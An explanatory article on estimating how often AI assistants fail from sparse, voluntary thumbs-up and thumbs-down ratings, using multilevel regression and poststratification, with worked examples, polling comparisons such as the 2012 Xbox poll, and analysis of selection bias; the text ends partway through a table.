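# Estimating AI failure rates from voluntary user feedback with multilevel regression and poststratification

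## The problem: inferring a failure rate from the users who choose to respond

Companies that run AI assistants want to know how often the assistants fail. Nobody can read every conversation, and most users leave without saying how theirs went. However, most assistants have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and many also have a form for reporting bugs or harmful replies. This feedback costs the company almost nothing to collect and comes from people using the assistant for real tasks, but only from those who choose to respond.

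Pollsters have long had the same problem when their respondents don't resemble the electorate. One standard remedy is multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), which estimates a rate for each of many small groups and then averages the estimates, weighting each by the group's true size. Whether MRP also works for feedback on AI systems depends mostly on why some users respond and others don't.

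### What the failure rate counts

A *conversation* is one thread between a user and an AI system. It consists of turns, each made up of a user's message and the system's reply. The *population* is every conversation the system had in a stated period, rated or not. A *failure* is a conversation in which the system did not meet a written standard for what it should do. That standard may be the user's verdict, but it doesn't have to be. For example, a program that runs but exposes its users' passwords unnoticed may satisfy the person who asked for it and still count as a failure.

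The *failure rate* is the share of all conversations in the population that failed. If Y is 1 for a conversation that failed and 0 for one that did not, the failure rate is the sum of Y over all N conversations, divided by N.

The analyst must decide which conversations to count in N. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) counted only conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot held in the United States between January and September 2024. The analyst must also decide whether to include automated traffic, deleted conversations and conversations from users who have refused any analysis of their data. Storage also limits which conversations can be studied. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used rated conversations to trace changes in the use of Anthropic's assistant Claude over about a year, because Anthropic keeps those for longer than ordinary ones.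 A company estimating last year's failure rate may likewise have mostly rated conversations left.

A rate per conversation can differ greatly from a rate per user. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, compared with 0.01% of messages. For suicidal planning or intent, the figures are 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, although the message count includes implicit signs and the user count only explicit ones. These figures describe what users write rather than what the system gets wrong, but the same arithmetic applies to failures. A user counts as soon as one message qualifies, so people who write more have more chances to count.

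Suppose a system fails in 15% of conversations, independently each time. A user with 17 conversations has about a 94% chance (1 − 0.85¹⁷) of seeing at least one failure. "Fifteen percent of conversations fail" and "nearly all regular users have seen a failure" would both be true. Averaging each user's failure rate can give a different number again. If one person has a single conversation, which fails, and another has 99, which all succeed, the failure rate per conversation is 1%, but the average of the two users' rates is 50%.

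Uneven use of this sort is normal. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, found that the median user of the Allen Institute's research assistant Asta made two queries, while a long tail of users made many more. A company deciding whom to compensate would want the failure rate per user. The rate per conversation is the natural measure of how reliably the system works, so it is the one to estimate here.

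### Ratings that include successes and reports that do not

*Opt-in feedback* is any rating or report that a user chooses to give without the company having sampled that user or conversation. It comes in two forms that support very different inferences.

Thumbs buttons collect reports of both success and failure, so an analyst can compute the share of each. In the 563,612 rated Claude interactions that Sharma and colleagues examined, from October 2024 to November 2025, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. This does not imply a failure rate of about 20% across all interactions. Sharma and colleagues warn against comparing rates in these data with rates in general traffic, because users chose whether to give a rating and may have picked out both the notably good and the notably bad interactions. The monthly share of thumbs-up rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, which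 could reflect a better assistant or a change in who gives ratings.

One-sided reports contain only complaints. For example, when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it asked users to describe harmful outputs on a web form (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024, *Constraining Participation*). Bug trackers and "report this answer" links work in much the same way. If every report is accurate, the share of failures among the reports is 100%, however often the system fails. Five hundred reports could come from an assistant that fails in 1% of its conversations or in 30%.

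If the company divides the number of reports by the number of conversations, it gets a reporting rate, which mixes how often the system fails with how often users bother to complain. A regression that predicts failure also needs examples of conversations that did not fail. Ordinary MRP can therefore use a mix of positive and negative ratings, but not complaints alone.

### How seldom users rate

Logs from Google give an unusually clear picture of how sparse ratings are. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied Cider Chat, an assistant built into the code editor that Google's programmers use. More than 10,000 people used it between March 10 and May 11, 2025. The researchers excluded people who were only trying it out by dropping everyone with ten requests or fewer, then randomly sampled 372 developers from the rest. Over the nine weeks, these developers held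 about 6,300 conversations, or 17 per developer on average, for a total of about 36,000 turns.

Every reply had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The developers used them on about 200 turns (0.6%), spread across about 120 conversations (2%). The percentage is higher for conversations because they averaged 5.7 turns each, and one rated turn is enough for the whole conversation to count as rated. A rating frequency is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts turns or conversations.

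The Google figures also show that ratings cluster. If the 200 ratings had fallen at random among the turns, they would have landed in well over 150 conversations. They landed in about 120, so some developers must have rated several turns in the same conversation. Clustered ratings carry less information than the same number of ratings from unrelated conversations. The analyst also needs a rule for conversations with mixed ratings, such as a thumbs-up on the second turn and a thumbs-down on the fifth.

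Nam and colleagues put the sparseness down to motivation: developers have little reason to interrupt their work to press a button (the study went on to look for a denser signal in the wording of the developers' prompts). Their sample leaves out the lightest users, so 2% is a figure for people who used the tool fairly often. Other products are in the same range, though each study counts in its own unit:

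- Haddad and colleagues found thumbs on fewer than 2% of the reports that Asta produced.
- *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a public website on which an AI system comments on research papers. Over thirteen weeks and 1,360 reviews, users voted 1.5% of the comments up and 1.0% down.
- *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026) covers a tool that corrects the essays of students learning English. The students rated about 3% of the comments they viewed, and 92% of the ratings were likes.

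*UXBench* (2026), which randomly sampled 400,000 turns from the logs of AI assistants, also found that likes and dislikes were extremely sparse compared with the signals in users' behavior.

Sparse ratings alone would be a modest problem for a large company. If a random 2% of 100,000 conversations received ratings, there would be 2,000 rated conversations, and the estimate of a true 15% failure rate would be within about 1.6 percentage points 19 times in 20. With 120 rated conversations, as in the Google study, the margin would be about 6 points. More traffic shrinks that error, but it doesn't remove any bias that arises because users choose whether to respond.

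### Two ways for a sample to be unrepresentative

Some of the imbalance is in traits that a company can observe, such as how often someone uses the product. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that daily users were more likely than others to have given thumbs ratings, though the association was weak. Among the 78 respondents who had used none of the feedback features, the most common reason, given by about a third, was not knowing that the features existed. The survey mostly recruited people who had already given feedback, and Cooper and Zafiroglu call it exploratory. Still, the pattern is what one would expect, and it was extreme among users of the student writing tool. *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* reports that 259 students gave ratings and 188 of them gave just one, while ten heavy users gave a median of 18.5.

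Suppose the only problem is that some kinds of users rate more often than others. Programmers, say, press the buttons twice as often as people who want help with a letter, but people in both groups are as likely to press one when the AI succeeds as when it fails. The ratings then contain too many coding conversations, which pulls the raw share of thumbs-down towards the failure rate for coding. The company can correct this by estimating a failure rate for each kind of conversation from the ratings, then weighting the estimates by the number of conversations of each kind in its logs. Pollsters use census counts to make the same correction when too many pensioners answer the phone.

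Now suppose that programmers press a button mainly when the code fails. Rated coding conversations will then have a higher failure rate than unrated ones. Giving coding its correct weight does not fix this, because the estimated failure rate for coding is itself too high. To correct it, the analyst would need to know how many unrated coding conversations failed, which is what the exercise was meant to find out. Pollsters can get the number of pensioners from a census, but the log contains no equivalent count of failures.

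Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, put the distinction into symbols. Let R equal 1 if a conversation received a rating and 0 if it did not. The raw average of the ratings estimates P(Y = 1 | R = 1), the probability of failure among rated conversations, whereas the company wants P(Y = 1), the probability among all of them. (Morandi and Viswanathan let Y stand for a satisfactory answer instead of a failure, which changes nothing in the argument.) Sort the conversations into groups, or *cells*, c, such as coding or writing. Reweighting the cells is enough if

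P(R = 1 | Y, c) = P(R = 1 | c),

that is, if within a cell the chance of a rating is the same for conversations that failed and conversations that did not. Statisticians call selection of this kind *ignorable*. The condition permits any difference at all between cells, so it asks for much less than a purely random sample. But Morandi and Viswanathan themselves call it a strong assumption, and they expect dissatisfied users to be overrepresented in feedback.

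We cannot tell from the ratings which case holds. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of how developers improved conversational models in live use, reports that the ratio of positive to negative ratings differs widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. The models may be better at one than at the other, or satisfied users may be more likely to leave a rating in one than in the other. The paper also describes a habit that neither explanation fully accounts for. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, around the thanks and goodbyes, and often give none to an early reply that asks a useful clarifying question. If users often abandon failed conversations before the goodbyes, this habit alone would make successes more likely than failures to receive a rating, which is the opposite of the bias that Morandi and Viswanathan expect.

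Tomlinson and colleagues kept the two kinds of data separate. They drew about 100,000 Copilot conversations uniformly from all traffic and another 100,000 from those with at least one thumbs rating. Because selection bias in the rated sample might be strong, they did most of their analysis on the uniform sample and used the rated one only to study users' reactions. The uniform sample shows what people ask for, but it includes conversations that nobody rated, so the failure rate still has to be estimated another way.

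### A population of 100,000 conversations

An invented population makes it possible to check each method against a known answer. An assistant holds 100,000 conversations in one month, in three kinds of task:

| Task | Conversations | True failure rate | Failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coding | 60,000 | 10% | 6,000 |
| Writing | 30,000 | 20% | 6,000 |
| Personal advice | 10,000 | 30% | 3,000 |
| All | 100,000 | 15% | 15,000 |

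The overall rate of 15% is the average of the three rates weighted by the number of conversations: 0.6 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.1 × 30%. An unweighted average would be 20%. Personal advice makes up a tenth of the traffic but a fifth of the failures, so even a modest excess of advice-seekers among the raters noticeably shifts the raw figure.

We assume for now that each rated conversation has one rating, which is a thumbs-down if the conversation failed and a thumbs-up if it succeeded. If selection is ignorable within each task, the raw share of thumbs-down is, apart from chance, an average of the three true failure rates with the wrong weights, so it lies between 10% and 30%. If users decide whether to rate based on how the conversation went, the share can be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

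The company's analyst can see the number of conversations for each task in the log and the ratings in the feedback system, each attached to its conversation. The analyst can't see the table's last two columns and has to estimate the 15% without them.

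## How multilevel regression and poststratification works

Suppose the assistant's users rate 0.5% of coding conversations, 1% of writing conversations and 4% of conversations about personal advice. Suppose also that selection is ignorable within each task, which is the most favourable case for the method. Apart from chance, the ratings will look like this:

| Task | Conversations | Share rated | Ratings | Thumbs-down | Share of thumbs-down |
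|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Coding | 60,000 | 0.5% | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| Writing | 30,000 | 1% | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| Personal advice | 10,000 | 4% | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| All | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 210 | 21% |

The raw share of thumbs-down is six points too high, because advice makes up a tenth of the conversations but 40% of the ratings. The share within each task is correct, however. *Poststratification* keeps those shares and weights them by the mix of tasks in the log:

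(60,000 × 10% + 30,000 × 20% + 10,000 × 30%) / 100,000 = 15%.

In general, let Nⱼ be the number of conversations in cell j, pⱼ the estimated failure rate in that cell, and N the total number of conversations. The estimate is

Σ Nⱼ pⱼ / N,

summed over all the cells. The list of all the Nⱼ is the *population table*. The shares of conversations that users rate do not appear in the formula, so the analyst doesn't need to know why advice-seekers press the buttons eight times as often as programmers. Summing over some of the cells gives the rate for part of the population. Without coding, for example, it is 9,000 failures in 40,000 conversations, or 22.5%.

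### Why the method needs a regression

With hundreds of ratings in every cell, simple averages are good enough. But three cells may be too few. Beginners may rate their coding conversations more often than experienced programmers, and the assistant may also fail beginners more often. The failure rate among rated coding conversations would then be higher than the rate among all coding conversations, even if failures didn't affect whether people left ratings. Splitting the coding cell by experience would fix this.

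Every such split multiplies the number of cells. Twelve kinds of task, twenty languages and four levels of past use make 960 cells, so 1,000 ratings average about one per cell. A cell with a single rating has an observed failure rate of 0% or 100%, and a cell with no ratings has no observed rate. *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, by Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, describes the same trade-off in polling. Treating a cell's respondents as a random sample of that cell is reasonable only when cells are narrowly defined, but narrow cells make the averages unstable.

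Gelman and Little (1997), in *Poststratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression*, proposed replacing the average in each cell with a prediction from a regression fitted to all the cells together. This let them use many more cells than the classical methods could handle. They tried it on American pre-election polls, with cells defined by state and the usual demographic variables. Park, Gelman and Bafumi (2004), in *Bayesian Multilevel Estimation with Poststratification*, applied the approach to polls from 1988 and 1992 and compared the estimates with each state's election result. The approach did better than the models then common in political science. They expected it to be used mainly for estimating opinion in each state from national polls, which often reach few people in a small state.

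A company that applies MRP to opt-in feedback needs it to correct bias as well as reduce the variance that comes from small numbers. Gelman, Goel and colleagues point out in *High-Frequency Polling with Non-Representative Data* that statisticians have mainly seen MRP as a way to reduce variance, not to correct bias.

### Variables and the population table

The analyst first chooses the adjustment variables that define the cells. Each variable must have a recorded value for every conversation, rated or not. In the tutorial *Introduction to MRP*, the survey asked about religion but the census data did not cover it, so the model could not include it. The survey also offered "Middle Eastern" as an ethnicity and the census data did not, so the tutorial counted those respondents as "Other". Similarly, a company can't adjust for the reason a user ticks on the feedback form, because unrated conversations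 have no form.

The population table then needs a count for every combination of values, such as the number of French coding conversations at each level of past use. Separate totals for French and coding conversations aren't enough. Pollsters usually have to estimate these counts from a census or a large survey. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues, 2026) warns that estimated counts generally make the final estimates more variable. A company has the advantage of being able to count conversations in its own log, but it must label the rated and unrated ones in the same way. If people label the task in rated conversations and a classifier labels the rest, "coding" may cover different kinds of conversations in each group.

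### The multilevel logistic regression

The next step is to fit a model to the rated conversations. With task, language and past use as the adjustment variables, a basic version is

Pr(Yᵢ = 1) = logit⁻¹(α + a[taskᵢ] + b[languageᵢ] + d[useᵢ]),

where

a[task] ~ normal(0, σ_task), b[language] ~ normal(0, σ_language), d[use] ~ normal(0, σ_use).

Here Yᵢ is 1 if rated conversation i failed and 0 if it did not. The function logit⁻¹(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The number inside the brackets is the log-odds of failure, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of failure to the chance of success. The baseline α is the same for all conversations. The terms a, b and d are *varying intercepts*, which raise or lower the log-odds from the baseline by a separate amount for each task, each language and each level of use.

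In the running example, with task as the only variable, a baseline of −1.48 and intercepts of −0.72 for coding, 0.09 for writing and 0.63 for advice reproduce the three failure rates. For coding, the log-odds are −1.48 − 0.72 = −2.20, so the failure rate is logit⁻¹(−2.20), or 10%.

The second line of the model makes it *multilevel*. It treats the twelve task intercepts as draws from one bell curve centred on zero, and does the same for the twenty languages and the four levels of use. The standard deviation σ_task measures how much tasks differ, and the model estimates it from the ratings along with the other parameters. This produces *partial pooling*, which means that when a task has few ratings, the model pulls its intercept towards zero, the average for all tasks.

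The model needs only 12 + 20 + 4 = 36 intercepts for the 12 × 20 × 4 = 960 cells, because it has one intercept for each category rather than one for each cell. If the cell for Finnish poetry has no ratings, the model still predicts it from the other ratings for Finnish and for poetry. Empty cells are normal in MRP. *Introduction to MRP* has 12,000 cells and 5,000 survey respondents, so at least 7,000 cells are empty.

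Adding the intercepts assumes that the gap between coding and writing, measured in log-odds, is the same in every language. If the assistant is unusually bad at legal questions in Portuguese, the model will miss this. The analyst can add another set of varying intercepts for pairs of values like this one, as *Introduction to MRP* does for education and age, among others. The tutorial's model also predicts each state's intercept partly from its region and its Republican vote in 2016, so that the estimate for a state with few respondents draws on data from similar states. A company could do the same for languages, for example using the amount of training text in each language.

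After fitting the model, the analyst calculates pⱼ for every cell in the population table and takes the weighted average of these probabilities. Averaging the log-odds first and then converting the result to a probability would give 14.0% in the running example instead of 15%, because logit⁻¹ is nonlinear.

### How uncertainty reaches the final estimate

A Bayesian fit yields thousands of plausible sets of values for α, the intercepts and the standard deviations, each set called a *posterior draw*. Values that fit the ratings better appear more often among the draws. *Poststratification*, a chapter of the guide to the statistical program Stan, describes how to poststratify each draw separately. One draw might put the failure rates at 11.2% for coding, 18.5% for writing and 31.0% for advice, which average to 15.4% over the population. Another might put them at 8.9%, 21.3% and 29.0%, which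 average to 14.6%. The mean of all these averages is the estimate, and the range that holds the middle 95% of them is the interval. Because each draw contains a whole set of cell rates, the interval allows for errors that cells share, such as a baseline that is too high everywhere.

With three cells that each contain many ratings, a simple formula gives nearly the same answer. The variance of the estimate is the sum of (Nⱼ/N)² × pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/nⱼ over the cells, where nⱼ is the number of ratings in cell j. The standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so the interval runs from roughly 12.5% to 17.5%. A random sample of about 790 conversations would be just as precise, so correcting the mix of tasks reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to about 790. The interval for the raw share is about as wide, but it runs from 18.5% to 23.5% and doesn't contain the true rate.

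Coding conversations account for 30% of the ratings but about two-thirds of the variance, because they have the largest weight. By the same formula, another 400 ratings of coding conversations would cut the margin from about 2.5 points to about 2.0, while another 400 ratings of advice conversations would leave it at about 2.5.

The interval accounts only for random variation. If selection were not ignorable, the interval would be just as narrow but could miss the true failure rate.

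### What has to be true

Giordano, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, give a recent formal statement of what MRP assumes. For ratings of an AI assistant, with R equal to 1 for a rated conversation, the main conditions are:

1. Rated conversations in a cell fail at the same rate as all conversations in that cell: P(Y = 1 | R = 1, j) = P(Y = 1 | j).
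2. Every cell that occurs in the population can also occur among the ratings: if Nⱼ > 0, then P(R = 1 | j) > 0.
3. The population table gives each cell its correct share of the conversations.

Giordano and colleagues call the equality of failure rates *invariance*. Kawano and colleagues call it *transportability*, while Kennedy and Gelman, in *Know your population and know your model*, speak of *equivalence*. It is the same condition as ignorable selection. By Bayes' rule,

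P(Y = 1 | R = 1, j) = P(Y = 1 | j) × P(R = 1 | Y = 1, j) / P(R = 1 | j),

so the rated conversations have the right failure rate exactly when failures are as likely to receive a rating as conversations in that cell generally.

The second condition, *overlap*, is that conversations in every cell have some chance of being rated. If a cell is empty by chance, the model can reasonably fill it in. But if the company's voice mode has no thumbs buttons, no voice conversation can receive a rating. The model can still produce an estimate for voice, but only by assuming that voice conversations fail as often as similar typed ones. Kennedy and Gelman give the example of a study of undergraduates, which can't show how an effect differs between young adults and the elderly.

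An out-of-date table would violate the third condition. If the analyst used counts from an earlier month, when coding was 50% of the traffic and writing was 40%, the overall estimate would be 16% instead of 15%, even if the failure rates for all three tasks were correct.

The model must also fit reasonably well, especially where it fills in cells with little data. Giordano and colleagues further assume that the observations are independent. The ratings at Google were clustered and therefore not independent, and ignoring such clustering mostly makes the interval too narrow.

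Giordano and colleagues also show how large the correction can be. In a survey that recruited through Twitter, 46% of 4,364 women married to men had kept their surname. MRP lowered the estimate for the US as a whole to 29%. *Raking*, a simpler method that weights respondents until the total for each variable matches the population, gave 26%. Giordano and colleagues say invariance is plausible here only as far as age, education, state and decade of marriage fully capture the decision to change names. They don't compare either estimate with a known national rate, so the example doesn't show whether either is right.

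### The Xbox poll of 2012

An election provides a true answer to check a poll's estimates against. During the last 45 days of the 2012 US presidential campaign, Wang and colleagues ran a poll on Microsoft's Xbox gaming platform. Respondents were not invited but found the poll on the home screen, and they could answer up to once a day. Each day's questions included whom they would vote for if the election were held that day. Before their first poll, respondents also gave their sex, race, age, education, state, party, political ideology and 2008 presidential vote.

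The researchers collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for the Republican, Mitt Romney, but Barack Obama won 52% of the votes cast for the two main candidates.

The eight background variables gave 2 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 51 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 176,256 cells. Wang and colleagues fitted two logistic regressions with varying intercepts, one for whether a respondent supported either main candidate and one for whether those who did supported Obama. Both models also used the state's vote in the previous election. The population table came from exit polls of 101,638 voters in 2008. The researchers chose these over the 2012 exit polls so that the method could in principle have been used during the campaign. The table was therefore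 four years old, and the polls behind it covered fewer voters than it had cells.

On the day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Obama's support was 0.6 percentage points from the result. Across the 50 states and the District of Columbia, the average error was 2.5 points and the median error 1.8. A national estimate could be accurate by luck if errors in different groups cancel out, so comparisons for smaller groups are a better test. Wang and colleagues checked 149 groups defined by two traits, such as sex and age, against the 2012 exit poll, and the median difference was 2.4 points. Among women aged 65 and over, who are not typical Xbox owners, Obama's support was 49.5% in the adjusted poll and 48.5% in the exit poll.

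This is good evidence that MRP can correct a badly skewed opt-in sample. However, it comes from only one election, and Wang and colleagues wrote up their model after the result was known.

### Why the Xbox adjustment could work

Much of the accuracy of the estimates came from the variables. How people voted in 2008 and which party they identify with strongly predict how they will vote, and Gelman and colleagues consider both variables important. The regression itself may have mattered less. They found that even raking produced plausible estimates from the Xbox data, though it seemed to overestimate Obama's support. The MRP estimates also changed little once the model included sex, age, state, race and party.

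Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014), in *The Mythical Swing Voter*, used the same poll to show what happens without the political variables. They followed 83,283 people who had joined before the first presidential debate on October 3, which Obama was widely thought to have lost. When they adjusted only for demographics, Obama's estimated support fell by six points in four days. When they also adjusted for party, it fell by only two or three points, because for two weeks after the debate Democrats were much less likely than Republicans to answer the poll.

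In a hypothetical demographic cell, half the people are Democrats, 95% of whom support Obama, and half are Republicans, 5% of whom do, so his true support is 50%. If Democrats become a fifth less likely to respond, his support among respondents falls to 45%, a false swing, since nobody has changed their mind. Selection within the cell is no longer ignorable, because Obama's supporters are now less likely to respond than Romney's. Splitting the cell by party fixes this, because within each party, supporters of both candidates are still equally likely to respond. Rothschild and colleagues could safely split by party because they had recorded each person's party before the debate, so switching candidates afterward could not change it.

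The remaining errors fit this explanation fairly well. Among the larger groups that Wang and colleagues compared with the exit poll, the adjusted estimate was within a point for white Democrats and white Republicans, but too favourable to Obama by seven points for white moderates and five for white independents. Party and ideology are least useful for predicting how moderates and independents will vote, so these groups have the most room for differences between people who answer and people who don't. But the estimate was also five points too high for white liberals, and the exit poll has errors of its own.

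The other reason is that supporting Obama or Romney was not in itself what prompted people to answer the poll. They came across it on a games console and had a preference whether or not they took part. The debate did affect who responded, but largely through party, which the researchers had on record. With an AI assistant, a bad answer may be the reason a user gives feedback. A respondent's 2008 vote was also nearly enough to predict whom they supported, whereas the log contains nothing recorded in advance that predicts nearly as well whether a particular conversation will fail.

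## What partial pooling across cells can and cannot do

An analyst who lacks one strong predictor of failure can try to make up for it with several weaker ones, such as the task, the language and the length of the conversation, but adding variables quickly leaves cells with no respondents. *Multilevel Calibration Weighting for Survey Data* (Ben-Michael, Feller and Hartman, 2023) sorts the 2,062 respondents to an October 2016 Pew poll by eight variables, including education, income, religion and party, which form 12,347 combinations in the population. With education alone, every cell contained a respondent. With five variables, cells holding almost a quarter of the population contained none. With all eight, the empty cells held more than three quarters of the population.

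If 1,000 ratings were spread uniformly at random across the 960 cells defined by task, language and past use, about 35% of the cells would get none and another 37% would get exactly one. Real traffic is concentrated in a few tasks and languages, so even more cells would be empty.

### No pooling, complete pooling and partial pooling

With *no pooling*, the estimate for each cell is the share of its own ratings that are thumbs-down. This is unbiased if selection is ignorable, but very unstable in small cells. With *complete pooling*, the estimate for every cell is the share of thumbs-down among all ratings. This is stable, but poststratification then has no effect. In the running example, the estimate would be 21% for every task and for the population. Partial pooling is a compromise between the two.

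A case study in the documentation of Stan compares no pooling, complete pooling and partial pooling on 18 baseball players, using each player's first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season. Roberto Clemente had hit safely in 40% of his and Max Alvis in 16%. Complete pooling estimates 27% for both, while partial pooling estimates 32% for Clemente and 22% for Alvis. Over the rest of the season, they hit 35% and 20%. Across all 18 players, the early averages, which are the estimates without pooling, missed the later ones by an average of 5.9 percentage points, and the partially pooled estimates missed by 3.4. Complete pooling did slightly better, at 3.1, because most of the early differences were luck, but it missed Clemente's later average by eight points.

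### Shrinkage with a Beta prior

The Beta distribution makes the compromise easy to calculate. Suppose that before seeing any ratings from a cell, the analyst gives its failure rate p a Beta(3, 17) distribution. The density is proportional to p²(1 − p)¹⁶ and the mean is 3/(3 + 17), or 15%. If users then give y thumbs-down in n ratings, the probability of that result is proportional to pʸ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʸ. By Bayes' rule, the new density is proportional to the product,

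p²⁺ʸ(1 − p)¹⁶⁺ⁿ⁻ʸ,

which is a Beta(3 + y, 17 + n − y) distribution with mean

(3 + y) / (20 + n).

The prior therefore works like 20 extra ratings, three of them thumbs-down.

| Ratings | Thumbs-down | Observed share | Estimate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | – | 15% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 19% |
| 4 | 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 40 | 30 | 75% | 55% |
| 400 | 300 | 75% | 72% |

Three thumbs-down in four ratings is weak evidence that a cell fails 75% of the time, so the estimate rises from the prior's 15% to only 25%. The 95% interval runs from about 10% to 44%. With 300 thumbs-down in 400 ratings, the prior hardly matters.

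### How the data set the strength of pooling

The prior is worth 20 ratings because of how much it assumes that cells differ. Si (2020), in *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, writes the pooled estimate for cell j as

(ȳⱼ + δⱼ × shared mean) / (1 + δⱼ), where δⱼ = within-cell variance / (nⱼ × between-cell variance).

Here ȳⱼ is the cell's share of thumbs-down and nⱼ is its number of ratings. Under Beta(3, 17), the cells' true rates have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, and the within-cell variance is 20 times the between-cell variance. So δⱼ is 20/nⱼ, which gives the same 25% for the cell with four ratings. If cells differed more, the prior would count as fewer ratings.

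In MRP the model estimates the spread from the ratings, so the analyst doesn't choose this number. The estimate can be very rough. In the baseball example, where each player has 45 real at-bats, the 80% interval for the strength of the prior runs from about 25 at-bats to more than 200. The form of the prior also affects the results. When the Stan case study replaces the Beta prior with a normal prior on the log-odds, the usual choice in MRP, the players' estimates range from 24% to 29% instead of from 22% to 32%.

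Cells with only one rating each can't, alone, show how much failure rates differ between cells. If 15% of these cells have a thumbs-down, every cell might have a failure rate of 15%, or 15% of cells might always fail and the rest never fail. This is one reason the regression estimates how much failure rates vary between tasks and between languages instead of comparing single cells. Each task and each language has many ratings.

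The value that the model pulls small cells towards also matters. Si shows that in the simplest version this is roughly the raw sample mean, which poststratification is supposed to correct. In the running example, with 1,000 ratings, a pull worth 20 ratings raises the expected estimate from 15% to 15.4%. With 100 ratings in the same proportions, the same pull raises the expected estimate to 17.5%, while the standard error falls only from 4.0 to 3.8 points. Pooling three cells of that size therefore makes the estimate of the overall rate less accurate.

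Partial pooling mainly helps the estimates for small groups, where Si found most of the improvement over other methods in simulations. To avoid pulling cells too far, Si recommends adding variables that predict the outcome. A small cell's estimate then moves towards the rate predicted for similar cells rather than the average of all ratings.

### What happens in an empty cell

In a cell without ratings, the estimate comes entirely from the model. Under the Beta(3, 17) prior, it is 15%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 33%. The regression usually uses more information than this prior, because it can combine ratings from other cells that share the task or the language.

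If nobody has rated a conversation about writing in Portuguese, that cell is empty, but the model can still estimate its failure rate. In the running example, the baseline is −1.48 and the intercept for writing is 0.09. If the intercept for Portuguese is 0.40, the log-odds are −0.99 and the estimated failure rate is 27%. The cell has no ratings to check this estimate against.

Adding an intercept for each pair of task and language does little to improve the estimate for a pair without ratings. That pair's intercept stays centred on zero, and the main change is a wider interval. If such intercepts have a standard deviation of 0.5, the 95% range for Portuguese writing runs from 12% to 50%, even if the analyst knows the other terms exactly. This range is reasonable only if pairs without ratings depart from the model's prediction about as much as pairs with ratings do. They may depart more, because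 a language that the assistant handles badly may attract few users and so few ratings.

Ben-Michael and colleagues warn that MRP can extrapolate away from the data unchecked. A company can at least measure how much it relies on extrapolation by using the population table to find the share of conversations in cells without ratings. If that share is 5%, a 20-point error in each of those cells moves the overall rate by one point. If it is 75%, roughly as in the Pew example, the same error moves the overall rate by 15 points.

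### Borrowing from neighbouring cells

The usual model pulls the intercepts of all categories towards the same average. This wastes information when the categories have an order. If a company sorts conversations by length into twelve bands, for example, the longest band probably fails at a rate closer to that of the second longest than to the average. Gao, Kennedy and colleagues (2019), in *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors*, build such knowledge into the model. In their *autoregressive* prior, the intercept for band k depends on the one before it:

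a[k] ~ normal(ρ × a[k − 1], σ).

The model estimates ρ, which sets how closely each band's intercept follows the previous band's. Fixing ρ at 1 gives a *random walk*, in which each intercept is centred on the previous one. For areas on a map, a similar prior pulls each area's intercept towards the average for neighbouring areas.

Gao and colleagues tested these priors on simulated polls with 2,448 cells, formed by 51 states, 12 age groups and 4 income groups. They varied how opinion changed with age and drew between 5% and 82% of the sample from the four oldest groups. With 100 respondents, most of them old, the random walk prior reduced bias for middle-aged people by close to 10 points compared with ordinary independent intercepts. With 1,000 respondents, the gains were a few points. In another simulation, which covered 52 areas of Massachusetts and oversampled those around Boston, the spatial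 prior reduced bias by more than 10 points. When the areas had no spatial pattern, it gave nearly the same estimates as the ordinary model.

Gao and colleagues saw no significant difference between the priors when there were only three or six age groups, so four levels of past use are probably too few to benefit from structured priors. The choice of prior also hardly changed the estimate for the whole population, both in most of the simulations and in a 2008 telephone survey in which 24,387 people answered a question on same-sex marriage. Structured priors would therefore be more useful to a company that wants a failure rate for each length of conversation than to one that wants only the overall rate. In the simulations, the chance of responding depended only on a person's cell, so selection was ignorable by design.

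### When every cell is wrong in the same direction

Pooling reduces variance, but it can't correct for selection inside the cells. Si gives the bias of the poststratified estimate as

Σ (Nⱼ/N) × (1 − ψⱼ) × (failure rate of rated conversations in j − failure rate of unrated ones in j),

where ψⱼ is the share of conversations in cell j that users rate. When users rate about 1% of conversations, 1 − ψⱼ is close to 1, and nearly the whole gap between rated and unrated conversations passes into the estimate.

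If the gap between the share of thumbs-down and the true failure rate were positive in some cells and negative in others, the errors would partly cancel, and pooling would smooth out some of the rest as if they were chance. Pooling can't remove a gap that all cells share. Suppose the share of thumbs-down is ten points too high in every task, for instance because users rate failures more readily than successes. True failure rates of 10%, 20% and 30% then appear as 20%, 30% and 40%. The model pulls small cells towards a mean that is also ten points too high, and the poststratified estimate is 25% instead of 15%. Nothing looks wrong in the fitted model, because the differences between tasks are still plausible and most of the error goes into the baseline.

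Collecting more ratings in the same proportions only narrows the interval around 25%:

| Ratings | Typical 95% interval |
|---:|---:|
| 100 | 15% to 35% |
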